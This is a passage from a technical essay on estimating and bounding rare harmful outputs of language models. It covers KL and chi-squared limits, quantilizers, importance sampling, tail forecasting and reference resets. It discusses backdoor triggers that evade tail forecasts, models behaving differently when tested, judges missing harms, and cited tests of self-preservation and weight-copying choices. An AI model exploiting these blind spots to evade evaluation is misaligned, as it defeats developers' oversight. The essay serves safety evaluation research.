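The larger obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute the cautious imitator for a language model, even approximately. An ensemble of trained models might stand in for the plausible set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the important possibilities. Taking the minimum doesn't remove a mistake that every member has learned.

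*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that can run on existing models. It draws a response from one of several models at random and tends to accept it only if enough of the others give it a similar probability. After R failed attempts, it gives no answer. If the user assumes that s of the models are safe, the method's rate of harmful outputs is at most R times the average rate of the s safest models. For example, with three models, two of which have a rate of one in a billion, s = 2 and R = 10, the limit is one in 100 million, however harmful the third model is.

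The method needs models that often give similar probabilities to the same text. If the two safe models in the example had an overlap of 20 percent, it would refuse at most 35 percent of the time. For long free-form text the overlap may be close to zero, in which case it would almost always refuse. In a test on images, one of three sources hid a credit card number in each picture. The method returned none of those pictures for 30 prompts, and with R = 4 it never refused. The test only checked that the mechanism works, and 30 prompts are too few to measure rates near one in a billion.

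Asking for help also works only if someone is available to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can only act or do nothing. When every situation is far from familiar ones, the learner cannot safely find out which actions are beneficial, so it cannot learn to do well without risking irreparable harm.

### When the reference moves

A model goes through several rounds of training, and each may use the previous round's result as its reference policy. The penalty then measures only the change made in the current round. Suppose three rounds each make a harmful output a hundred times more common, taking its probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand. The minimum KL divergences for the three rounds are 0.00000036, 0.000036 and 0.0036 nats, about 0.0037 in total. With a fixed reference, the same increase requires at least 0.0128 nats. Splitting the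 increase into more rounds lowers the total further.

| Number of stages | Rise in each stage | Total minimum KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million times | 0.0128 |
| 2 | 1,000 times | 0.0059 |
| 3 | 100 times | 0.0037 |
| 6 | 10 times | 0.0016 |
| 60 | 1.26 times | 0.00012 |

Moving the reference makes little difference for outputs that stay rare, because even 0.0128 nats is a small part of an ordinary KL budget. It does more damage when it lets a rare behavior become common. With a 6-nat cap, one training stage can raise an output's probability from one in a billion to 0.32. If the reference is then reset to the resulting model, a second stage with the same cap can make the output certain using about 1.1 nats. Going from one in a billion to certainty against the original reference would take 20.7 nats.

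The same thing happens with a penalty. If each stage reaches the optimum for the same reward, it multiplies the odds of the harmful output by exp(Δr/β), so i stages have the same effect as one stage with coefficient β/i. With a reward advantage of 1 and β = 0.1, one stage raised the rate from one in a billion to about one in 45,000. A second would raise it to one in three, and a third to 99.99 percent. Real runs stop short of the optimum and different stages use different rewards, but a reward error that persists across stages would compound in this way.

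Developers have practical reasons to replace the reference model. *Scaling Up RL* does so because the KL term can come to dominate the training loss and leave the model hardly changing. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes standard reasoning runs as stalling after a few hundred steps for this reason. The reset therefore comes just when the penalty has started to hold the model back.

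Resetting may also make the reward more accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that it led training toward policies whose reward changes less when their weights change slightly, and that the reward model was more accurate for those policies. Resetting also improved results on a summarization task. Better accuracy on typical responses makes widespread exploitation of the reward model less likely, but the experiments did not measure rare harmful outputs.

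*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, warns that refreshing the reference model changes what the KL figure means and weakens the anchor to the base model. It recommends keeping the original reference and using a larger β or stopping earlier, unless the algorithm is designed for a moving reference. A developer who refreshes the reference can still record the divergence from the original model. This would reveal large drift that the stage-by-stage figures miss, but not a small rise in a rare output.

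## Measuring rates too small to see in testing

A developer cannot tell from the KL divergence whether the rate of harmful responses has risen from one in a billion to one in a million. The obvious way to measure the rate is to sample responses and count the harmful ones. But even at the higher rate, a sample of 100,000 responses has only about a 10 percent chance of containing any.

### What a clean test rules out

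Suppose a test of n independent responses finds no harmful ones. If the true rate of harmful responses is q, the chance of this result is about e^(−nq), which is about 5 percent when nq equals 3. So after a clean test, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To rule out a rate of one in a million at that confidence, the developer needs about three million responses with no harmful ones.

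A test of three million responses can distinguish the two rates in the running example. It would find no catastrophic outputs 99.7 percent of the time if the rate were one in a billion, but only 5 percent of the time if it were one in a million. A test of that size is large but feasible, since a service with a billion queries a day answers that many in under five minutes. However, a clean result is still consistent with any rate up to one in a million, which at that service would mean up to a thousand incidents a day.

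Measuring a rate takes more data than ruling it out. If a model produces harmful responses at rate q, the number found in n responses has a relative standard error of about 1/√(nq), so reducing the error to 10 percent requires about 100 harmful responses.

| Rate | Clean responses needed to rule it out | Responses needed to measure it within about 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million |
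| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion |
| 1 in 36 trillion | 108 trillion | 3.6 quadrillion |

The last row gives the incident rate at which a service handling a billion queries a day would have a 1 percent chance of any incident in a year. Counting incidents to show that a model's rate is below this would take about 300 years of the service's traffic.

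This limit also affects the reference values researchers use to check other methods. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares several estimators with rates that earlier researchers had found by running small models on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. At a rate of one in a billion, that many inputs yield about four events, so the standard error of the reference value is 48 percent of the rate itself.

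### Probabilities in place of counts

Counting harmful responses records only whether each response was harmful. A language model also assigns probabilities to responses it did not produce, and these can show how close a query came to causing harm. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a response to it shows the behavior in question. The rate q is the average elicitation probability over all queries. If the behavior is producing one particular sentence, multiplying the probabilities of its tokens gives the elicitation probability without any sampling. A probability of 10⁻¹² is then as easy to compute as one of 0.1.

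Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them. Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as one half. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one incident when the model answers each query once,

1 − (1−u₁)(1−u₂)…(1−uₙ),

where u₁ to uₙ are the elicitation probabilities. For three queries at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.2, the worst-query risk is 0.2 and the aggregate risk is 0.21. In a large deployment the two can be far apart. Jones and colleagues found cases in which the aggregate risk was high although no single query was likely to elicit the behavior.

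### Extrapolating to the worst queries

A test with 1,000 queries probably does not include the worst query in a million. The forecasting method estimates how bad that query would be from the pattern among the worst queries in the test. It relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes how the largest values in a sample behave as the sample grows. For many distributions, these values follow one of three patterns, and the method assumes the one named after the statistician Emil Gumbel.

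The calculation starts by converting each elicitation probability u into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln u). A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, and a probability of one half has a score of 0.37. The next step takes the ten highest scores among the m test queries and estimates, for each, the share S of queries that score at least as high. For the highest score this share is about 1/m. Under the Gumbel pattern, ln S falls along a straight line as the score rises, so the method fits

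ln S = aψ + b

to the ten points by least squares, with a negative. The worst of n queries should be the one with S = 1/n. Solving for its score gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a,

and the forecast probability is exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). (The paper prints b with the opposite sign in its last line, which doesn't follow from the line before.)

The logarithm of the forecast probability shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in a thousand has 10⁻⁴, so none of the first thousand looks alarming. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If it keeps doing so, the worst query in 10,000 has a probability of about 0.002, the worst in 100,000 about 0.017 and the worst in a million about 0.065.

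For their main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to give a particular harmful sentence or a key word in it. They then used small sets of queries to forecast the results for large ones. For comparison, they also made forecasts with the log-normal method, which fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the queries in the small set, typical as well as extreme.

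Gumbel-tail forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 percent of misuse cases. Across all sizes of test and deployment, the forecasts were that close 72 percent of the time. They were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that should have stayed in testing.

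The average error of these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72 percent of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. So the method is usually close but very wrong when it fails. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude for this and other tests.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
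| Misuse, worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse, behavior frequency, from 1,000 queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Misuse, aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices, worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices, behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The last two rows come from a test without hostile users. A model wrote 100,000 system prompts, which are standing instructions that set up an assistant for a setting such as a business or a medical service. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then answered two-option questions in which one option showed power-seeking, self-preservation or an attempt to copy its own weights or other important information elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that it chose that option. The published errors combine all three traits.

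The error of 0.06 is low partly because, for some questions, the test prompts had already pushed the probability over one half, which left little to forecast. For questions where no test prompt had done so, the Gumbel-tail error was 0.19 and the log-normal error was 0.28. Jones and colleagues also caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

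Their largest deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. They argue that forecasts for billions of queries need only "slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six orders of magnitude, and they have not tested whether the trend holds that far. In their experiments with automated attacks, the forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so for larger deployments.

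A deeper limitation is that the line reflects only the queries in the test. If training has made harm certain on one prompt in a million and left all others alone, 1,000 test queries will almost surely include none of the affected prompts. The line will then be fitted to the ten highest scores among ordinary prompts. The method can forecast harm that grows steadily worse toward the tail, but it cannot find a separate group of dangerous prompts, such as those containing the trigger phrase that makes the poisoned models described earlier misbehave.

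### Ten thousand answers to the same request

The probability of a fixed sentence is easy to compute, but the same harmful content can take many other forms. Including them requires sampling whole responses and judging each one. Jones and colleagues did this on a smaller scale with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 or 500 responses per query and checking for a key word. They correctly forecast whether the worst query would exceed a probability of one half 75 percent of the time.

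*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests and used an automated judge to score them. The table gives the percentage of requests to which each model responded harmfully, first in a single response generated by choosing the most probable token at each step, and then at least once in the 10,000 random samples.

| Model | Single most-probable response | At least once in 10,000 samples |
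|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 63.9 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0 | 27.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3 | 17.9 |

Sampling one response per request can miss large differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 look almost equally safe in the first column, but in the second column Llama-3.1-8B fails on nearly three times as many requests as Phi-4. More sampling can also reverse a ranking. Llama-3.1-8B responds harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when there are few samples, but to more after about a thousand.

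Some of the increase could come from errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, then 63 percent of requests would appear to have a harmful response even if the model never gave one. Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9 percent suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, a rate above about one in 50,000 would have made Olmo's figure higher. But the judge may be less reliable on text from other models.

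These results also show that testing only one wording of a request can greatly underestimate the risk. For the same study, the language model Grok-3 wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests and refused to paraphrase the other four. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of 0.00000013 of responding harmfully to the original wording, but 0.28 for the most effective paraphrase. For Phi-4, the estimates were 0.00000093 and 0.19. Even if Llama never responded harmfully to the other 24 paraphrases, its average rate over all 25 would be about 0.011, some 86,000 times its rate for the original wording.

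A test that includes many wordings can do better. *Estimating Tail Risks* randomly chose 30 percent of the paraphrases as a test set and used them to predict the chance that the worst query in a larger set would exceed a given threshold. If a share F of test queries lies below the threshold, that chance is 1 − Fⁿ for n new queries. The predictions were close to the results for the remaining 70 percent. But because the split was random, most requests probably had paraphrases in both groups, and it is easier to predict results for new wordings of known requests than for new requests.

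### Sampling from a model in which the event is common

Estimating a probability like 0.00000013 by counting would take tens of millions of responses to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks* instead uses importance sampling. The idea is to draw responses from a different model, the proposal, in which the event is common, and then correct for the difference. Let π be the model under test, g the proposal, and h(y) a function that is 1 if response y is harmful and 0 otherwise. Then

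q = average of h(y)·π(y)/g(y) over responses y drawn from g.

This holds because the average is a sum over all responses, each weighted by g(y). That weight cancels the g(y) in the denominator, leaving the sum of π(y)·h(y), which is q. The identity requires g to give some probability to every harmful response that π can produce. An evaluator computes π(y) and g(y) from the models' token probabilities, which requires running both models on each sampled response.

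Suppose the proposal g produces a harmful response half the time, and every harmful response is 500,000 times as likely under g as under π. Each harmful response then counts as 1/500,000, so the estimate is about 0.5/500,000, or one in a million. With 128 samples, the standard error is about 9 percent of the estimate. Sampling directly from π would take about 128 million responses to reach the same precision.

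The same samples can also show whether training raised the rate. Replacing π(y) with π0(y) in the formula gives an estimate of the rate before training, without any new responses or judgments. This works as long as the proposal distribution covers the harmful responses of both models.

Coverage is the hard part. Yang and colleagues separate the error of the estimate into two sources. With n samples, the squared relative standard error is

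(1/n)·[(1−r)/r + C/r],

where r is the probability of the event under the proposal. The first term is large if the proposal rarely produces the event. In the second, C measures how unevenly the proposal has raised the probabilities of different harmful responses (it is the chi-square divergence between the two models' distributions within the event). If every harmful response has become more likely by the same factor, C is zero. The rescaled policy that raises a harmful rate at the lowest possible KL would therefore be an ideal proposal, though finding it exactly requires knowing the answer already.

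An uneven proposal can give a wrong estimate that looks precise. For example, a harmful output might take two forms, with probabilities of 0.0000002 and 0.0000008, and the proposal might make the first form common but leave the second as rare as before. A run of 1,000 samples will almost always contain many examples of the first form and none of the second. The estimate will then be about 0.0000002, a fifth of the true rate, with a small apparent error. In about one run in 1,250, the second form will turn up and push the estimate to around 0.001, a thousand times too high. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible runs is correct, but a developer usually has just one run.

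*Estimating Tail Risks* creates its proposals by altering the tested model's internal activations, then adjusts them to stay closer to that model so that the importance weights vary less. For most requests, 1,000 samples from the proposal gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary samples. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and about 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts on harmless prompts, where it helped most when the bad responses were rarest.

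The smallest rates in the study, including the figure of 0.00000013, cannot be confirmed by counting, because an event that occurs once in a million responses will usually be absent from 10,000 ordinary samples. Even if ten of 10,000 responses were harmful, the 95 percent interval for the rate would run from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The paraphrases with the highest estimates did produce harmful responses after relatively few ordinary samples, which supports the high estimates but not the low ones. The experiments also cover only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering.

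### Checking estimates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues test importance sampling on much rarer events by choosing events whose probability they can compute another way. In the simplest case, GPT-2 Small continues the words "Once upon a time" and the event is that a certain token appears anywhere in the continuation. At each position, the model assigns a probability to that token coming next. The sum of these probabilities until the token first appears is an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Every continuation provides such an estimate, including the vast majority in which the token never appears. For the rarest events, this method gave reference values accurate to about 1 percent.

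A proposal for such an event must make it millions of times more common. The method trains a copy of the model to produce the event, using a signal that can improve before the event has ever occurred, such as the average log-probability of the target token. Unlike methods that learn from examples of the event, it doesn't need examples that may be impossible to collect when the event is this rare. A KL penalty against the original model discourages the copy from settling on one form of the event during training.

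The penalty can do this once the event is no longer rare in the copy's responses. The software adjusts the penalty's strength during training according to how much the importance weights vary. When the strength was fixed, a low setting let the copy concentrate on a few responses, and a high setting kept the event too rare.

The main test measured how many samples each method needs for 95 percent of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. For 50-token continuations and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, ordinary sampling needed about 92 million samples and the trained proposal about 1,100. Training the proposal takes a fixed amount of extra computation, including another 38,400 samples. Counting that, the method was still about 950 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, and for events in this range the gain exceeded 800 times at every length and level of accuracy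 shown. With 128 samples after training, 95 percent of estimates for events as rare as one in a billion were within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

The gains shrink quickly as events become more complicated. The table covers three events in which GPT-2 Small must produce certain words in order within ten tokens, at the same standard of accuracy. A gain below 1 means ordinary sampling was more efficient.

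| Words, in order | Probability | Ordinary samples | Proposal samples | Gain in samples | Gain including training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, and | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 12 | 0.017 |
| the, was, village | 0.0000058 | 521,040 | 512 | 1,020 | 7.6 |
| the, was, connect | 0.0000013 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 2,090 | 35 |

The figures for ordinary sampling again follow the rule of three, because an estimate from ordinary samples comes within a factor of ten once the sample is likely to contain the event at all. In the last row, three divided by the unrounded probability, 0.00000125, is 2.4 million. When the words could come in any order, the best gain with training included fell to 11, since the proposal had more forms of the event to cover. Gains on Gemma-2, a model with 2.6 billion parameters, were large but generally smaller than on GPT-2.

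So importance sampling can estimate rates as low as one in a billion, but only for small models and events designed to be checkable. A command that destroys a company's records has no reference value to check the estimate against. Training a proposal for it would also require a signal that covers all the main ways of giving the command. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary condition, such as the appearance of a delete command, as the signal and counting only the cases that meet the full definition. If the signal misses a common route to the harm, the result will be a confident underestimate, as described above.

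### Reaching a rare event in steps

Importance sampling requires the probabilities of whole responses, which a company may not give to outside testers. Splitting, another classical method, needs only the responses and a score that rises as they get closer to the event. The evaluator writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If one response in ten exceeds a first level of severity, one in ten of those exceeds a second, and so on through six levels, the probability of exceeding the sixth is one in a million.

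*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies this to prompts. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 that led to the most severe responses. It then makes small random changes to those prompts and keeps a changed prompt only if its response is still above the current severity level. Each further level takes 900 new responses. Reaching one in a million this way would take about 5,500 responses, compared with three million for the rule of three. However, the error grows with each level because the new prompts resemble the ones they came from.

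They measured two kinds of wasteful behavior: responses of at least 20,000 tokens and near-total repetition. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 20,000 tokens on an estimated 1.3 percent of prompts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting did so on about one in 3,000. The first estimate took 1,900 responses and the second took 3,700. In nearly all the long GPT-5.4 responses, hidden reasoning used up the whole allowance, and the user would have received no text. For four combinations of model and behavior with known rates, the average of five estimates agreed with ordinary sampling.

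Eshra and colleagues stress that none of these figures is a rate for ordinary use. Their prompts come from random points that software converts into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, so they don't resemble what people type. A provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the initial prompts to Claude. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. The method provides a common set of prompts for comparing models.

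Splitting also hasn't yet been shown to work for very rare events. The smallest probability in the main results is about one in 4,300, and Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy beyond the range they checked. Catastrophic outputs are harder still to measure this way because splitting needs intermediate levels. A response that reaches 5,000 tokens is partway to 20,000, but an agent may make no mistakes before it runs a single command that wipes the records.

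### Which way an estimate should err

Researchers also disagree about how to score estimates of tiny probabilities. A common measure, squared relative error, gives an estimate of zero a penalty of 1 and an estimate ten times too high a penalty of 81, so a method that always returns zero scores better than one that consistently overestimates by a factor of ten. Yang and colleagues therefore count errors in orders of magnitude and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

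Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much worse an underestimate is. For a true rate q and an estimate q̂, the loss is

the integral from q to q̂ of (t − q)/(t + ε)^α dt,

where ε is a very small number that keeps the loss finite. A further weight, q^(α−2), makes the same relative error count about equally for common and rare events. At α = 1.5, underestimating by a factor of ten costs the same as overestimating by a factor of ten. At α = 2, it costs about 4.8 times as much.

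In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, the input was random, and the event was a particular token becoming the most probable next one. Methods that searched for inputs causing this event often found none for the rarest tokens and returned zero. An older method that recombines parts of the model's internal activations tended to overestimate the probability, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's method, which applies splitting to activations, was closer to the truth on average but erred more widely in both directions. It did better than the older method, or about equally well, at α = 1.5, but worse at α = 2.

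The second setting seems to better reflect the consequences of a wrong estimate when deciding whether to release a model. An estimate ten times too high may delay the release or lead the developer to pay for an unnecessary safeguard, while one ten times too low could mean a thousand incidents a day when the developer expected a hundred. But the experiments used single tokens and models of one to four layers, and Parulekar and Liu call their method a diagnostic tool, not a way to certify safety.

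### Users, judges and behavior under test

All these methods need someone to define the harmful event first. An estimator that can measure a one-in-a-million rate of deleted records gives the developer no information about a harm nobody defined. A KL penalty needs no such definition, since it applies to any change in the model, including changes nobody thought of.

The estimates also depend on which prompts people will send. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave changes in use for later work. If a wording that elicits harm 28 percent of the time makes up one query in a billion during testing, then spreads online and becomes one in a million, it adds about 280 incidents a day at a billion queries a day, even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecasts on live traffic, which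 would catch gradual changes but might be too late for a sudden one.

A judge's errors matter more as the event gets rarer. If a judge misses half of all harmful responses, a test of three million responses in which it flags none rules out only rates above two in a million. If it always misses one kind of harm, the test can't put an upper limit on the rate of that harm, however many responses it covers. *Estimating Tail Risks* warns that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful behavior that its judge fails to detect.

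False alarms can overwhelm importance sampling in particular. In the earlier example, where the proposal produces the event half the time, each harmless response has a weight of about 2, and each harmful one has a weight of 1/500,000. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response among 1,000 samples, that adds 0.002 to an estimate that should be 0.000001. A person can find the response by its large weight and check it, but someone has to do this and decide correctly what counts as harm.

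A model may also behave differently when its input shows that it is being tested, even if it has no intention to deceive. For example, training could tie a destructive command to details that appear only in real company systems. If a model causes harm once in a million real tasks and never in simulated ones, the developer will see no harm even in three billion simulated tasks. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates the probability of harm given the test prompt. Replaying recorded user requests makes a test more realistic, but for an agent, the developer still has to simulate the files and services that its commands would affect. A limited release to real users avoids the simulation, but the developer then learns the rate from actual incidents.

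## Regularizers that limit every output instead of the average

A developer who cannot measure a rate near one in a billion could instead limit training in a way that guarantees the rate stays low. A KL cap does little to guarantee this, because rare outputs hardly affect the average it limits. Other measures of the distance between the trained policy π and the reference policy π0 give more weight to outputs where the ratio π/π0 is large, and one of them limits that ratio for every output. The stricter measures also restrict useful learning more.

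### What each limit guarantees

The strictest limit is a cap c on the probability ratio, so that π(y) ≤ c·π0(y) for every response y. Adding this up over the harmful responses gives

q ≤ c·p.

The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the average of (π(y)/π0(y) − 1)² over responses drawn from π0. As with KL, sorting the responses into harmful and harmless ones cannot increase the divergence. For those two outcomes it equals (q−p)²/(p(1−p)), so

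q ≤ p + √(χ²·p(1−p)).

The Rényi divergence D of order α, for α above 1, is the logarithm of the average of (π(y)/π0(y))^(α−1) over responses from π, divided by α−1. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio as α grows. After the same sorting, the harmful outcome contributes q·(q/p)^(α−1) to the average, which cannot exceed e^((α−1)D). Solving for q gives

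q ≤ (p·e^D)^((α−1)/α).

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that π and π0 give to any set of responses. A limit of ε allows

q = p + ε,

because training can take ε of probability from harmless responses and move it all to harmful ones.

The table gives the highest rate that each limit allows for two base rates. The KL row solves d(q‖p) = 1 numerically.

| Limit | Base rate 1 in a billion | Base rate 10⁻¹⁵ |
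|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio of 10 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Rényi, order 10, 1 nat | 1 in 51 million | 1 in 13 trillion |
| χ² of 1 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Rényi, order 1.5, 1 nat | 1 in 720 | 1 in 72,000 |
| KL of 1 nat | 1 in 17 | 1 in 30 |
| Total variation of 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

These budgets are not equally strict. A ratio cap of 10 permits up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, of KL divergence, so by that measure it is looser than the 1-nat KL cap. The comparison still shows how each bound responds when the event becomes a million times rarer. The highest allowed rate falls by a factor of a million under the ratio cap, by a factor of a thousand under χ², by less than half under KL, and not at all under total variation.

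A χ² limit also allows more ordinary learning than a KL cap with the same guarantee. A KL cap would have to be about 0.0003 nats to keep a one-in-a-billion event below one in 32,000. That cap would let a response with a base rate of 10 percent rise to 10.7 percent, whereas a χ² limit of 1 would let it rise to 40 percent.

But a χ² limit of 1 does not prevent the rise from one in a billion to one in a million. That rise adds about 0.001 to χ², 170 times what it adds to the KL divergence but only a thousandth of the limit. At a billion queries a day, the χ² limit allows about 32,000 daily incidents, compared with 10 under the ratio cap.

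Chi-squared penalizes harm confined to a few prompts much more heavily than KL does. Making the harm certain on one training prompt in a million adds only 0.000021 nats to the average KL divergence but about 1,000 to the average χ². If the average χ² is at most 1, the rate of harm on those prompts can reach only about 3 percent.

### Why total variation does worse than KL

Cohen and colleagues prove that a cap on total variation distance from the reference policy can be dangerous even when that policy perfectly copies trusted people. Under such a cap, the policy with the highest expected utility raises the probability only of actions that maximize utility. Moving a given amount of probability counts the same toward the cap whichever action receives it, so the policy gains most by moving it all to the highest-utility actions, however improbable they were under the reference policy. This is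 harmful in the case they worry about, where near-maximal utility means disaster.

A KL cap does better than a total variation cap because it rules out any outcome that is impossible under the reference policy, while a total variation cap can let the probability of such an outcome rise from zero to ε. Cohen and colleagues also claim that KL regularization keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. The KL row of the table shows that this claim is too strong for ordinary budgets.

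The per-token threshold in *Tmax* works like total variation, because it limits absolute changes in probability.

### Quantilizers

A quantilizer applies a ratio cap. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it as a safer alternative to an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a quantilizer starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and chooses at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10 percent.

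The top 10 percent of actions hold a tenth of the original probability, so choosing only among them makes no action more than ten times as likely as before. If costs are never negative, the expected cost is therefore at most ten times that of the original distribution, whichever actions turn out to be costly. Taylor also shows that quantilization is optimal among strategies with this kind of guarantee.

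Quantilization's guarantee depends on which way the utility function errs. According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee holds when the function can underrate actions only by a limited amount, even if it can overrate them without limit. If it can also underrate actions without limit, only copying the original distribution has any guarantee. A catastrophe that the utility function fails to penalize is an overrated action, so quantilization suits the problem of rare harm.

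The post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* describes a simple version for language models, which samples N responses from π0 and returns the one that scores best. The chance that any of them is harmful is at most N·p, so q cannot exceed N·p even if harmful responses always score best. This limit applies to every query in deployment, including prompts unlike any in training. A penalty applied only during training does not guarantee this.

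MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. When harm depends on a sequence of actions, the caps on each action multiply. The harmful reply described earlier needed three unlikely choices, so a cap of 10 on each choice would allow it to become 1,000 times as likely. A cap of 2 on each token would allow a 1,000-token response to become 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely. For the whole response to become at most 10 times as likely, each token could become only about 0.23 percent more likely on average.

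Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed rewards: driving a car out of a valley, controlling a hopping robot and playing video pinball. Their true performance was better than that of reinforcement learning agents on all three. However, only one quantilizer, which imitated the top 1 percent of hopping demonstrations, substantially outperformed plain imitation. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task the theory covers. The quantilizers were networks trained on the best demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution to which the guarantee applies. The datasets contained between 380 and 3,835 demonstrations, too few to reveal much about events with probabilities near one in a billion.

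### Whether a KL penalty is a form of quantilization

KL penalties and quantilization both improve on a trusted distribution while limiting how far they depart from it, and some people who work on AI alignment describe a KL penalty as a more elegant form of quantilization. Every quantilizer also satisfies a KL cap. For example, choosing from the top tenth of responses gives a KL divergence of exactly ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

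But most policies that satisfy the KL cap are not quantilizers. A 2.3-nat cap also allows a policy that raises a one-in-a-billion event to 13 percent of responses, while the quantilizer keeps it at or below one in 100 million.

A KL cap also lets expected cost grow by an arbitrarily large factor. Suppose a one-in-a-billion event costs a billion dollars and nothing else costs anything, so the expected cost under π0 is one dollar per response. With one nat of KL divergence, a policy can raise this to about 59 million dollars, and the factor grows without limit as the event becomes rarer and proportionally more expensive. A χ² limit of 1 holds the expected cost to about 32,000 dollars, though this factor also grows as the event becomes rarer. A ratio cap of 10 limits the expected cost to ten dollars, however rare the event is.

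Carey makes a related claim, that methods which maximize a weighted sum of reward and imitation can lose arbitrarily badly. Carey's example is a strategy that always takes the same action when the possible actions form a continuum. That strategy would have an infinite KL penalty, so the example doesn't apply to KL penalties, but the billion-dollar event shows that the conclusion does apply to a KL cap.

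A KL penalty comes closest to limiting every output when rewards are bounded. If every reward lies between 0 and R, the optimal policy makes no response more than e^(R/β) times as likely as it was under the reference model. With R = 1, this caps the ratio at about 22,000 for β = 0.1 and about 485 million for β = 0.05. These caps are loose, and they are guaranteed only at the exact optimum, which training only weakly pushes the model toward on rare outputs.

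### What strict limits cost

A ratio cap limits useful responses as much as harmful ones. If the reference policy solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, a cap of 10 lets training raise that rate to at most one in 100,000. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* makes the same point about a model that imitates good people. It is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve problems in quantum chemistry, because both are unlikely under the distribution it starts from. The post suggests prompting the model to imitate an unusually capable person. That can make success more common before any optimization, but it also changes the reference distribution, so the rate of harmful responses may change too.

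For a fairer comparison, each limit in the next table is just loose enough for training to raise a useful response from a base rate of one in a million to half of all responses. The last column gives the highest rate that the same limit allows for a harmful event with a base rate of one in a billion.

| Measure | Limit needed for the useful response | Highest harmful rate allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio | 500,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
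| Rényi, order 10 | 13 nats | 1 in 1,000 |
| χ² | 250,000 | 1 in 63 |
| KL | 6.2 nats | 1 in 3 |
| Total variation | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |

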